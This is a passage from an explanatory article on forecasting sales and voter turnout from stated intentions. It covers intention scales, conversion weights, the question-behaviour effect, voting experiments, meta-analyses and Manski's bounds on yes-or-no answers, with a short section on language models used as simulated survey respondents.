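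They also tried forecasting without data on past purchases, which a company launching a new product doesn't have. They assumed that household characteristics affect intentions and purchases in the same way, and took the correlation between intentions and purchases from a review of other studies. This version predicted 56 car buyers. But they had tried correlations of 0.15, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.92 and reported the results for 0.53 because it predicted best, which a company couldn't know before a launch.

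Wright and MacRae (2007) reached a very different view of overstatement in *Bias and variability in purchase intention scales*. They pooled the results of published studies in two meta-analyses and found that intention scales were unbiased on average, and that probability scales did even better.

Both findings can be true. The face-value forecast was too low for used cars in 1948, when many people bought without having planned to, and too high for computers in 1987, when few people made unplanned purchases. So researchers who study new and fashionable products will keep finding that face-value forecasts are too high, while a pool of studies covering many kinds of products may show no overstatement.

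How accurate ratings appear also depends on whose answers a researcher checks. In the invented figures for Morrison's model, barely half of the people who said "definitely" would buy, even before the model allowed for any bias, yet total purchases matched the average rating. A manager who followed up only the keenest respondents, instead of comparing total purchases with the average rating, would wrongly conclude that people exaggerate.

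### How far the probability scale can miss

Researchers in New Zealand tested the Juster scale on durable goods, services and groceries. In 1991 Day and colleagues concluded from two of these studies, and from earlier work elsewhere, that the scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intention scales. Parackal and Garland (2006), in *Investigating the Contextual Requirements of the Juster Scale*, reviewed the New Zealand research and a 1971 study of the same three kinds of product. Individual forecasts ranged from 17 per cent too low to 245 per cent too high. In the wider literature, forecasts were reasonably accurate for cars and less so for other durables.

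Parackal and Garland suspected that the rest of the questionnaire was part of the cause. Researchers often added the scale to surveys about something else, or asked about a long list of products one after another, so earlier questions could affect later answers. In a 1994 New Zealand survey, people gave themselves a higher chance of buying a laser disc player than people did in the same survey a year later, even though the product had only just come on the market and its prospects should have been improving. In 1994 the question followed a series about videos and video shops, but the 1995 questionnaire had only one question on that subject. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys were also a year apart and differed in other ways.

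Parackal and Garland then tested whether people need information about a product before they can judge their chances of buying it. They asked respondents how likely they were to replace their mobile phone with one that could connect to the internet, which was new at the time. Some respondents saw only a short description, while others could first follow links or use a search engine to read more. Among 460 business customers, the average stated chance of buying within a year was much the same in every version, and a national sample gave a similar result. However, Parackal and Garland compared only the respondents' answers and did not check who bought the phone.

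### What people mean by "likely"

A forecaster who uses a verbal scale without fitted weights usually assigns evenly spaced probabilities to the answers. On a five-point scale, "extremely unlikely" counts as 10 per cent, "somewhat unlikely" as 30, the neutral answer as 50, and the two likely answers as 70 and 90. *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* (Brownback, 2026) describes research at the University of Arkansas that tested this convention. In two online surveys of about 1,200 Americans each, Brownback and his colleagues asked people to translate the verbal answers into probabilities from 0 to 100.

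People generally gave the unlikely answers higher probabilities, and the likely answers lower ones, than even spacing implies. They distinguished between all five answers on the five-point scale. On a seven-point scale, some neighbouring answers had nearly the same probability, and people seemed to have particular trouble with answers containing "slightly". The probabilities varied least for "extremely unlikely" and generally most for "extremely likely".

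The surveys measured what respondents meant by the words but did not track what they later did. Still, they suggest that some apparent overstatement arises because analysts misread the words. If respondents mean 75 per cent by "extremely likely" and the analyst reads it as 90, purchases will fall short of the forecast even if the respondents are perfectly calibrated. The opposite happens at the bottom of the scale, where most respondents often are, so the total forecast could be too high or too low.

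Fitted weights avoid this problem because they convert the word directly into a purchase rate. The cereal forecast doesn't depend on what people think "probably" means, provided they mean the same thing by it as the people who rated the earlier products. Surveys can also avoid the problem by asking respondents for a probability. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz recommended both methods in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002), and Brownback adds that probability questions take respondents more time and effort.

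### When intentions follow sales

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997), in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, compared correlations between intentions and purchases across a varied collection of existing studies to find what strengthens or weakens the link. The correlation was higher for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for nondurables, and for short periods than for long ones. It was also higher when people were asked about a specific brand or model than about a whole category. For durable goods, the correlation was 0.76. The 0.53 that Sun and Morwitz preferred comes from a 1988 review by Sheppard and colleagues, which covered many kinds of behaviour besides buying.

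A correlation shows whether intentions and purchases rise and fall together, but not whether their levels match. If twice as many people always said they would buy a product as bought it, the correlation between the two totals would be perfect, yet every uncorrected forecast would be 100 per cent too high. Morwitz and colleagues' results therefore help a company judge whether intentions track purchases closely enough for a conversion rule to work, and Wright and MacRae's help it judge whether it needs such a rule.

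The pattern fits the conditions under which Armstrong (1985) expected intentions to be most useful: the purchase is important, the person who will decide has a plan and can carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change that plan. A planned car purchase in the next six months meets most of these conditions. A product that is not yet in shops meets few of them, because buyers may still have to learn about its price, reviews and competitors. This is a problem for companies because they have no sales history to use instead when a product is new.

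### Surveys against last year's sales

A company can often make a decent forecast for an existing product at no cost by assuming that sales will stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether purchase intentions could improve on that forecast. They used data on car purchases in France and the United States and on American subscriptions to wireless telephone service, a new and growing market in the 1990s. The samples ranged from 100 people for each wireless survey to more than 120,000 for each wave of the later American car survey.

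For cars, the rival forecast was simply that the purchase rate would not change. For wireless service, it added half of the past growth trend. Armstrong and colleagues then made four forecasts from the surveys, each of which carried something over from the previous period:

- the purchase rate of every answer group
- the purchase rates of just two groups, intenders and nonintenders
- the average bias
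- the estimates in Bemmaor's version of Morrison's model, which lets the two groups change their minds at different rates.

The table shows each method's average error as a fraction of the error from assuming no change, so lower is better. It leaves out two of the four wireless series, which gave similar results.

| Series and forecast period | Forecasts | Past sales | Every group | Two groups | Average bias | Bemmaor | All four combined |
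|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89, 6 months | 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65, 12 months | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French cars, 1978–87, 14 months | 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Wireless, 1993–96, 2 months | 24 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Wireless, 1993–96, 12 months | 4 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

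Every survey method was more accurate than past sales in every series, and combining the four methods cut the error by about a third. It was much less clear which of the two simple corrections was better. For American cars in the 1980s, carrying over the average bias worked far better than reusing the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders, but in France it hardly improved on last year's sales. More detailed weights did not reliably help. In France, separate rates for each point on a ten-point scale did worse than rates for two broad groups, probably because the rates for some of the smaller groups were unstable. In the wireless data, the detailed weights did slightly better.

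The three car series contain only 17 forecasts, ten of them French. In the French series, about 20 per cent of a sample of 2,190 to 2,890 people bought a car each year, and forecasts of no change from the previous year's purchase rate missed by an average of only 0.66 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the purchase rate by about 0.8 points in a random sample of that size, so there may have been little real change in the market to predict. Because the same people stated their intentions and reported their purchases, the intentions could also reflect peculiarities of that year's sample, which the previous year's purchase rate could not.

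For wireless service, Armstrong and colleagues checked the forecasts against purchases by a separate sample of households and against figures for the whole market. Forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate than those based on past sales. They made this check in case being surveyed had changed what people bought, but it also answers the objection about sampling. They had no such check for cars.

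### The study that found the reverse

Three years earlier, Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found "very little support" for using buying intentions to forecast sales of durable goods. They used monthly surveys by the Conference Board, an American business research organisation, which asked whether anyone in the household planned to buy a car or house within six months. Past sales predicted later sales better than the survey answers did.

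Armstrong and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by swapping the two studies' methods. When they applied their average-bias method to the Conference Board data, past sales still gave better forecasts than intentions for all six kinds of car and house purchase. When they applied the earlier study's method to their own data, intentions still gave better forecasts. The difference must therefore come mostly from the data.

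Lee and colleagues suspected problems with both the question, which allowed only "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the sample. The Conference Board surveyed about 3,000 households a month but never checked what they bought, so Lee and colleagues had to compare the answers with national sales figures. If 8 per cent of 3,000 households planned to buy a car, chance would typically move that share by half a percentage point, which could easily hide a real change in demand. National sales figures have no such sampling error, which gives the forecast from past sales an advantage.

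The French samples were no larger, so sample size alone cannot explain why intentions gave better forecasts there. But the French forecasts only had to predict purchases within the sample, whereas a carmaker wants to know what the whole country will buy. The Conference Board data are closer to that problem. It is a harder one, but the wireless results show that a survey can help solve it, at least in a market that is changing quickly. When sales barely change from year to year, a survey adds little and may introduce more error than it removes. Both studies also covered whole product categories, so they do not show whether intentions predict a single brand's sales better than its past sales do.

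### Simulated consumers

Some researchers now use language models in place of people in concept tests. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier and colleagues tested this on 57 surveys about personal care products, containing 9,300 human ratings. When the models picked a number directly, their ratings had an unrealistic spread. The researchers therefore had each simulated consumer reply in free text, then converted the reply into a rating by measuring how close its meaning was to a reference sentence for each point on the scale. With this method, the simulated panel reached 90 per cent of the agreement expected if the human survey were repeated.

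The study measured how well the ratings matched other people's stated intentions. It did not test whether the ratings predicted sales. A simulated panel that copied human ratings perfectly would also copy any overstatement in them. For the cereal, the panel could estimate how many people would give each of the five answers, much more cheaply than a survey, but the company would still need data from past launches to set the weights.

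## How asking about a purchase or a vote changes what people do

A forecaster can fit a conversion rule only on people who answered a survey, but most of the people in the forecast never took it. If answering the question changes what people do, the rule will fit the respondents but be wrong for everyone else. Researchers call this change the question-behaviour effect.

Commercial forecasts are exposed to it. BASES, a forecasting model from the research company ACNielsen, multiplies purchase ratings by the rates at which earlier respondents bought, such as 75 per cent for the top answer. Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz gave this example in an article for MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, that summarises their 2005 paper *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*

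The error may not show up in the total. Suppose the survey influenced some of the 1,000 people in the earlier car example, making intenders keener to buy and nonintenders less keen. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Answer | People | Bought after the survey | Would have bought without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 50 | 41 |
| No | 900 | 90 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 140 |

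A rule fitted on the respondents happens to give the right total for people outside the survey, but it exaggerates how much a change in intentions affects purchases. If the number of intenders doubles to 200 the next year, the rule predicts that people outside the survey will buy 180 cars, when they would buy only 170.

### One question about cars and computers

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, tested whether asking people about their intention to buy a car or personal computer affects their purchases. The question was about the whole category, not a brand ("How likely are you to purchase an automobile?"). People who answered it once went on to buy significantly more than people who had not answered it.

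Repeated questions had a different effect on people with low intentions, who became less likely to buy the more often they answered. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product. This can bias surveys that return to the same households every few months, because the nonintenders in the sample may gradually become less likely to buy than nonintenders elsewhere. The bias matters because, as Juster pointed out, nonintenders as a group usually make most of the purchases.

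One explanation is that the question brings existing opinions to mind, and people then act on them. Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004), in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, tested this on 285 American students using five Canadian chocolate bars not sold in the United States. The students read ratings of the bars and wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked one of them. Some then answered a general question about how likely they were to try a Canadian bar. At the end, everyone chose a bar to keep. The general question made students more likely to choose a bar they liked and less likely to choose one they disliked, provided their opinion of it was fresh in their minds.

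A question about a category can therefore change which brand people choose. In earlier work by the same two researchers, after a general question, people who already used a brand were more likely to buy it again, and first-time buyers were more likely to choose the market leaders. A company that measured its market share among people it had surveyed could get the wrong figure even if the survey did not change total sales.

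Other researchers think that the question makes people uncomfortable about falling short of their own standards, or that imagining an action makes it come more easily later. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question–behavior effect*, sort the proposed explanations into four families and suspect that several processes are at work. For a forecaster, it matters whether the question makes everyone keener or makes people act more consistently with what they already think. If everyone becomes keener, purchases rise by a constant, which is easy to subtract. If people act more consistently, the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders change in opposite directions, as in the table.

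### Estimating the answers of people nobody asked

To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare intenders who answered the survey with intenders who did not. The second group cannot be identified directly because its members never stated an intention. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz therefore estimated what unsurveyed customers would have answered. The method required purchase records and background data for a group of surveyed customers and a similar unsurveyed group.

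First, the researchers ran a regression on the surveyed customers to find how stated intentions varied with personal characteristics and past behaviour. They used it to predict an intention for every customer in both groups, then measured how strongly predicted intentions correlated with purchases in each group. They used predictions even for the surveyed customers, whose real answers they had, because a real answer contains information that isn't in the background data. Comparing real answers in one group with predictions in the other would have made the surveyed customers look more consistent than they were.

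The car example shows why this works. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are well off and 15 per cent of them intend to buy, compared with 5 per cent of the other half. After the survey, 16 per cent of the well-off group and 12 per cent of the others buy a car. Without the survey, the figures would be 15.5 and 12.5 per cent. The groups' intentions differ by ten points, and their purchase rates differ by four points with the survey and three without it. Dividing each purchase difference by ten points gives the gap between the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders. The gap is 40 points with the survey and 30 without it, and calculating the second figure doesn't require asking the unsurveyed group any questions.

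With this method, a researcher would need about 38,000 people in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that one-point change statistically significant. Chandon and his colleagues used three large field studies, one of customers of a French online grocer and two of American consumers, covering cars and personal computers. On average, the correlation between predicted intentions and purchases was 58 per cent higher among surveyed consumers than among similar consumers who were not surveyed. In the grocery study, a difference of one point on the five-point intention scale was associated with €52.71 more profit per customer in the surveyed group and €23.95 more in the unsurveyed group. A manager who relied on the surveyed customers would have overestimated the extra profit from keener customers by a factor of more than two.

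The researchers also found that the surveys raised purchases among people with positive intentions and lowered them among people with negative ones. They concluded that answering a survey makes people remember their intentions and act on them, and that existing models overestimate total purchases when most people's intentions are positive.

### Whether the two groups are alike

Comparing surveyed and unsurveyed people shows the effect of asking only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Assigning people to the groups at random makes them similar on average, but only if everyone chosen for the survey answers it. People who agree to a survey may differ from those who refuse, including in ways that age, income and past purchases do not capture.

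People who agree to take part in a voting survey can be much more likely to vote than people who are not surveyed. In a Seattle experiment reported in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) telephoned registered voters around the election of November 1986 and looked up who had voted. Turnout was 86.7 per cent among people who agreed to take part, but 47.6 per cent among those for whom the callers had no working telephone number. The questions themselves had no detectable effect, so a researcher who simply compared respondents with everyone else would have wrongly attributed a rise in turnout of up to 39 points to the survey.

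The Seattle researchers avoided this mistake by calling one randomly chosen group the week after the election. People in that group had also answered the telephone and agreed to a survey, but too late for it to affect whether they voted. Their turnout was 87.0 per cent, almost the same as in the groups called before the election.

The same kind of selection could also affect the results for groceries, cars and computers, but the surveyed consumers do not seem to have been keener to buy in general. If they had been, they should have bought more at every level of predicted intention, but those with negative intentions bought less than their counterparts outside the survey. People who answer surveys may still be more likely to carry out their plans, which would raise the correlation between intentions and purchases even if the question had no effect.

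### Sixty students and a presidential election

The best-known evidence that a question can change behaviour comes from voting, where official records show who voted and researchers need not rely on what people say afterwards. It began with a study of charity work by the psychologist Steven Sherman in 1980. When he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society, 49 per cent said they would, and 31 per cent agreed when the request came. Only 4 per cent agreed among people who had made no prediction. Sherman called these predictions "self-erasing" errors, because making the prediction helped to bring it about. (Training an AI model to predict its own behaviour could raise a similar problem if the training also changed the behaviour.)

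Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tested the effect of that question on students at Ohio State University the evening before the 1984 presidential election. Callers asked 60 registered students whether they knew where their polling place was and when it opened. They then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask the student to predict if they would vote. Students who said they would vote also had to give their most important reason.

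All 32 students who made a prediction said they would vote, and local records showed that 26 of them (81 per cent) did. Of the 28 who made no prediction, 16 (57 per cent) voted. Four students said they had voted elsewhere, which the researchers could not confirm, but the gap between the groups was 23 to 25 percentage points however those four were counted.

This effect could make a turnout forecast too high. A pollster who fitted a conversion rule to the first group would count each yes as 0.81 of a voter. If the pollster then applied that rule to similar students who had made no prediction, and who would presumably also have said yes, the forecast would be 81 per cent turnout when the real figure was 57 per cent.

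But 60 students is a very small sample. If one of those 26 had stayed at home, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers acknowledged that it narrowly missed that level on a stricter version of their test. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, with 62 students, the difference was about ten points and was not significant.

### Larger trials

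Greenwald's group thought the 1986 experiment had failed because nearly all the participants were going to vote anyway, so they looked for the effect again in a quieter Seattle primary in September 1987. Of the people they asked for a prediction, 41 per cent voted, compared with 34 per cent of the rest. With 451 people, that difference was not quite significant even on a one-sided test. Nearly all of it came from people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. In that group, 59 per cent of those asked for a prediction voted, compared with 33 per cent of those not asked. The researchers had not expected the effect to be confined to this group, and because they found the pattern by dividing up a small sample, it needs testing on a new one.

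Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003) ran that test in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*. They telephoned 1,160 registered voters in a New England town in the two days before the March 2000 presidential primary. Callers drew cards to decide whether to ask for a prediction, a reason for voting, both or neither. This separated the prediction from the reason, which the 1984 experiment had combined. Turnout did not differ significantly between the four groups, according to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Asking for a prediction also made no difference among people with low, moderate or high past turnout, so the Seattle pattern did not reappear.

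This trial studied adults voting in a primary, while the Ohio students were voting for a president, and the researchers thought such differences might explain the conflicting results. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could produce a gap of around five points between people who made a prediction and people who did not. An effect of 25 points is therefore very unlikely in this population, but an effect of two or three points is still possible.

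In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) looked for an effect of that size in a much larger experiment. Before the 2008 presidential primary, they assigned 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania to one of three telephone scripts or to no call. The first script reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. The second added a question about whether they intended to vote, and the third added further questions about when they would go, where they would set out from and what they would be doing just before.

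Turnout was 42.9 per cent among people assigned to no call and 43.4 per cent among those assigned to the intention question. Callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists, so a rise of 0.5 points overall means about 2.0 points among those they reached. The standard error of that estimate was 1.5 points, too large to rule out zero. Turnout rose more clearly, by 4.1 points, among people reached with questions about making a plan. This rise occurred only in households with one eligible voter, which the researchers had not predicted. A pollster who asks when and how people will vote may therefore change their behaviour more than one who asks only whether they will.

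### The average across studies

Meta-analytic estimates of the average effect range from small to almost zero. They are in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results for different kinds of behaviour. The last column of the table uses a standard conversion to show what each effect would mean for a purchase rate of 14 per cent, as in the car example.

| Meta-analysis | Average effect | 14 per cent would become |
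|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all 116 tests | 0.24 | 20 per cent |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 18 per cent |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 health trials | 0.06 | 15 per cent |
| The same, six preregistered trials only | −0.02 | 14 per cent |

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) covered studies of health, charity, shopping and other behaviour. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. The corrected effect size includes an estimated 18 such missing results.

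For consumer behaviour alone, the average effect was 0.34, but much of this research consists of experiments on students. The effect was 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in the field, and 0.31 for students and 0.12 for other people. It also shrank as the time between question and behaviour grew. A survey asking ordinary households about buying a car within a year combines a field setting, non-student respondents and a long interval, all of which are associated with smaller effects. Questions asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for questions about intentions. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a forecaster who switches from asking about intentions to asking for predictions should not assume that the new question leaves behaviour unchanged.

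*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials. Six were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their methods in advance and could not choose an outcome to report after seeing the data. These six had nearly 60,000 participants in total and showed no effect, while the other 37 had an average effect of 0.09. Preregistration may not fully explain the difference, since the six trials also covered different behaviours, such as bowel cancer screening and organ donation, and their results varied a good deal. Among trials with a low risk of bias, preregistered or not, the average effect was still 0.07.

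The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a routine survey to raise total purchases or turnout by much. A survey could still affect conversion rules without most of these studies detecting it, because they compare the average behaviour of people who answered a question with that of people who did not. In the invented car example, they would find no effect because both totals are 140, even though the survey changed the purchase rates of intenders and nonintenders. The grocery, car and computer studies looked for that kind of change and found it, but three studies are limited evidence, and the better-controlled voting and health trials did not test for it.

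### Fitting the rule on an unasked group

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz advise companies to keep a control sample of consumers whose intentions they do not measure. The company should draw this sample at random from the same list as the survey sample, before contacting anyone. It should then use sales records to track the purchases of everyone on the list, including people who ignored the survey, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem from Seattle.

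The simplest use of the control group is to correct the total. If 14 per cent of the survey sample and 12.6 per cent of the control group buy, the company can multiply its next forecast by 0.9. This method needs no background data, but it assumes the question will have the same effect next time. It also does not correct any exaggerated response to changes in intentions.

To correct that too, the company can predict intentions for the control group from background data and fit the conversion rule to that group's purchases. But the characteristics used to predict intentions may also affect purchases directly. Well-off people are more likely to say they will buy a car, and they are also more able to buy one when the old car breaks down, so the estimated effect of intentions may include an effect of income. The company can check for this in the survey sample by fitting one rule to predicted intentions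 and another to people's actual answers. If the two rules differ greatly, the one based on predicted intentions will probably be unreliable in the control group as well.

An online shop that already records every purchase can do all this cheaply. A control group can't help with the first forecast for a new product, because nobody has bought it yet. But if the company leaves some households out of its concept tests and follows their purchases after each launch, it can gradually replace its respondent-based weights with ones that apply to people who weren't surveyed.

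## What a yes-or-no answer can reveal at best: the high school class of 1972

Every correction described so far relies on records of what earlier respondents later did. Charles Manski, an economist then at the University of Wisconsin, asked how much a forecaster could learn from yes-or-no answers without such records if the people answering made no mistakes. He showed that even then, the answers only narrow the share of people who will act to a range 50 percentage points wide.

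Manski circulated the analysis in 1989 and published it in 1990. At the time, most economists ignored stated intentions because people often failed to do what they had said they would. Demographers used them, but looked for someone's mistake whenever total intentions did not match what people later did. After the 1970 fertility survey overstated how many women would have more children, the demographers Westoff and Ryder suggested that the women had wrongly expected the future to resemble the present. Manski replied that intentions and births could differ by that much or far more even if every woman had judged her chances correctly.

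### The best case

Whether people act depends partly on what they know when they answer the survey and partly on events that have not happened yet. A school leaver asked in the autumn whether she will be studying a year later knows her grades and savings, but not whether a college will admit her. In Manski's best case, she has what economists call rational expectations, meaning that she knows how likely each such event is and what she would do in response. She therefore knows her true probability of studying, which might be 70 per cent.

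She can't answer "70 per cent" on the survey, so she gives the more likely of the two answers. She says yes if her probability is above one half and no if it is below. This gives Juster's threshold an exact value.

Suppose that 600 people out of 1,000 say yes. Each of them has at least a 50 per cent chance of acting, so between 300 and 600 of them should act. The 400 who say no each have at most a 50 per cent chance, so between 0 and 200 of them should. The total is somewhere between 300 and 800. In general:

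P(yes)/2 ≤ P(act) ≤ (1 + P(yes))/2

The range is always half the scale wide. A bigger sample would give a better estimate of P(yes), but it would not show where in the range the true value lies. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, calls this an identification problem, as opposed to the statistical problem of having too few respondents. In a conversion rule, the weight for a yes is between 0.5 and 1 in the best case, and the weight for a no is between 0 and 0.5. A forecaster needs data on behaviour or extra assumptions to narrow the weights further.

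Manski's clearest example is a population in which everyone has a 51 per cent chance of acting. They all say yes and 51 per cent act, so a forecast that takes their answers at face value is 49 percentage points too high, although nobody has made an error. The forecast can just as easily be too low. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (Das, Dominitz and van Soest, 1998) gives the example of a group of households that each have a 40 per cent chance of buying a car. They will all say no, and 40 per cent will buy one.

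The problem is worse in relative terms for rare acts. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something, all of them will truthfully say no, but about a thousand will do it. A million people who would never do it would give the same answers.

In these examples, individual errors do not cancel in the total as Schweiger hoped, because everyone gives the same answer and so all the errors are in the same direction. Rational expectations do not guarantee the balance of errors that made the 1948 new-car forecast accurate.

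The bounds also bear on whether people exaggerate their intentions. Sun and Morwitz attribute part of the shortfall in car and computer purchases to overstatement. But 44 per cent of the car intenders and 49 per cent of the computer intenders bought, and with so few respondents neither figure is clearly below one half, so everyone could have answered honestly and correctly. That would require an unusual population, though, because the rate among intenders falls to one half only if every one of them has exactly a one-half chance of buying. Anyone who was nearly certain to buy would have raised the rate.

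The best case also conflicts with a common way of using intentions. Demographers often fitted a regression that predicted behaviour from a person's background and stated intention together. Such a model can predict a 30 per cent chance for people who said yes but whose background makes the behaviour unlikely. The best case, however, assumes that respondents have taken their own background into account, so the rate must be at least one half in any group of people who said yes, however the researcher defines the group.

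### What the students did

Manski tested the bounds on the National Longitudinal Study of the High School Class of 1972, which followed Americans who had left school that year. In autumn 1973 respondents said whether they expected to be doing each of five things in October 1974. A year later they reported what they had been doing in the first week of that month. In the best case, every percentage in the first column below should be at least 50, and every percentage in the second at most 50.

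| Men's activity in October 1974 | Men who expected it | Share of them who did it | Share of other men who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 7,143 | 80% | 42% |
| Academic courses | 4,829 | 67% | 6% |
| Military service | 966 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Vocational or technical courses | 1,929 | 16% | 3% |
| Homemaking | 246 | 9% | 0.4% |

Men's answers about work, academic study and the military fitted the bounds, but those about vocational courses and homemaking missed by a wide margin. Women's answers about work, academic study and homemaking fitted the bounds, those about the military narrowly missed, and those about vocational courses were about as far off as men's.

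The totals for vocational courses also fail the test. Since 17 per cent of men expected to take one, at least 8.5 per cent should have done so, but only 5 per cent did. Nearly 2,000 men expected to take one, too many for chance to explain the result. The two questionnaires differed slightly, for example in their instructions for marking answers, and Manski allowed that this might matter. He offered no explanation for the failures because he thought finding one would take serious research into how people answer such questions.

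Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. When only one man in twenty takes a vocational course, the share who take one among those who did not expect to could hardly exceed 50 per cent, however inaccurate their answers were. So for uncommon activities, only the people who said yes provide a real test.

The results of the fertility survey were also mixed. In that survey, 66 per cent of intenders and 12 per cent of nonintenders had more children, and both rates fit the bounds. But the survey also asked intenders whether they meant to have their next child within two years. Only 41 per cent of those who said yes had a child in that time, compared with 29 per cent of those who said no. Women seem to have been better at predicting whether they would have another child than when.

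In his 1992 paper, Manski allows for people saying yes at a threshold other than one half, since a person may mind one kind of wrong prediction more than the other. If the threshold is t, people who say yes should act at a rate of at least t, and people who say no at a rate of at most t. The share of the population that acts then lies between t × P(yes) and P(yes) + t × P(no).

Any threshold between 29 and 41 per cent would fit the answers about the timing of births. For the men in the class of 1972, however, the answers about vocational courses require a threshold between 3 and 16 per cent, and those about work require one between 42 and 80 per cent, so no single threshold fits both. The men may have had a different threshold for each question, but a researcher who can choose the threshold after seeing the results can explain any result except one in which the people who said yes acted less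 often than those who said no.

### When one event moves everyone

Another weakness of the test is that the bounds apply to people's probabilities, but a researcher observes only how many of them acted. The two match in a large sample if the events that decide each person's behaviour are mostly separate, such as one person's illness and another's promotion. Manski calls this condition the absence of aggregate shocks.

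Suppose 1,000 people will buy a car if the government cuts a tax and will not buy one otherwise, and the chance of a cut is 70 per cent. All of them correctly say yes, because they are more likely to buy than not. If the government leaves the tax alone, none of them buys, and a researcher who compares answers with purchases will conclude that they were bad at predicting their own behaviour. Asking another 100,000 people would not help, because their purchases all depend on the same decision. The strikes that cut the supply of new cars in autumn 1964 were a milder case, affecting many of Juster's households at once.

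Manski could not think of an event between autumn 1973 and October 1974 that would explain the answers about vocational courses. Such an event would have had to stop five out of six of the men who expected to take vocational courses from taking them, while letting two-thirds of those who expected to take academic courses do so.

Repeating a survey over many years should help, because the shocks will differ from year to year. Das and colleagues compared what Dutch heads of household expected to happen to their incomes with what did happen, using annual surveys from 1984 to 1989. The answers had five categories, from a strong decrease to a strong increase, so they first had to extend Manski's bounds. With more than two categories, the bounds depend on whether people choose the most likely category or the one that contains their mean or median expectation. The best case failed in at least four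 of the five years, with people on average underestimating their future income. With only five years of data, Das and colleagues could not tell whether households were too pessimistic or the economy had done unexpectedly well several years in a row.

### Asking for the probability, or for a decision today

If people know their probabilities, a survey can ask for them. The average of 1,000 correct probabilities is the share of those people who can be expected to act. In Manski's example everyone would answer 51 per cent, which would also be the forecast. Percent-chance answers therefore give a single forecast where yes-or-no answers give only a range, although an event that affects many people at once can still make that forecast wrong.

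As a partial remedy, some surveys add a third answer. The US Census Bureau's fertility question, for example, allowed "yes", "no" and "uncertain". The third answer helps only if the researcher knows where respondents draw the lines between "no" and "uncertain" and between "uncertain" and "yes", and if all respondents draw them in the same places.

Election polls often ask instead how people would vote if the election were held today, which Manski calls a forced-choice question. In his example, a candidate is due to have a medical examination before election day. A voter prefers this candidate if the candidate is healthy, and the opponent if the candidate is severely ill. If the chance of good health is 60 per cent, a voter who is asked for a prediction should name the candidate, because the examination will probably go well.

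Someone voting today would have to choose without knowing the result. If the voter thinks electing a sick candidate would be three times as bad as electing a healthy one would be good, voting for the candidate has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the voter should choose the opponent. Both answers are honest and correct. For forecasting, Manski prefers the question about the future because a researcher can use the answer without knowing how the voter weighs risks.

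### Do people have probabilities to report?

When Manski wrote his first paper, survey researchers rarely asked for probabilities, because most of them believed that people could not answer sensibly. Some psychologists argued that people think about uncertainty in words and that surveys should let them answer that way. By the time Manski published *Measuring Expectations* (2004), a decade of surveys had tested whether people could give sensible probabilities. People were as willing to answer percent-chance questions as verbal ones, and they used the whole scale, although sceptics had told Manski that they would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American telephone survey that he ran with the economist Jeff Dominitz, typically at least 95 per cent of people answered questions about simple events. The interviewers first asked for the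 chance of rain the next day, so that people could get used to the scale.

In another survey, people gave the chance that an investment in shares would gain value over the next year, and some answered again six months later. Those whose first answer was 10 percentage points higher than other people's gave a second answer about 4 points higher on average, so the answers were not just numbers invented on the spot. Manski concedes that none of this proves that people think in probabilities or use them to make decisions. People answer verbal questions just as readily, and nobody can observe the belief behind either kind of answer.

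He also does not defend the best case as a description of real people. By 2004 he thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally correct. A student trying to work out what a degree will be worth faces the same problem as an economist studying the question, and economists disagree about the answer. The bounds show the most that yes-or-no answers can reveal, though real answers may reveal less.

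People predict some things more accurately than others. Manski and Dominitz compared the average probabilities that one sample of workers gave in 1994 with what a new sample reported in 1995.

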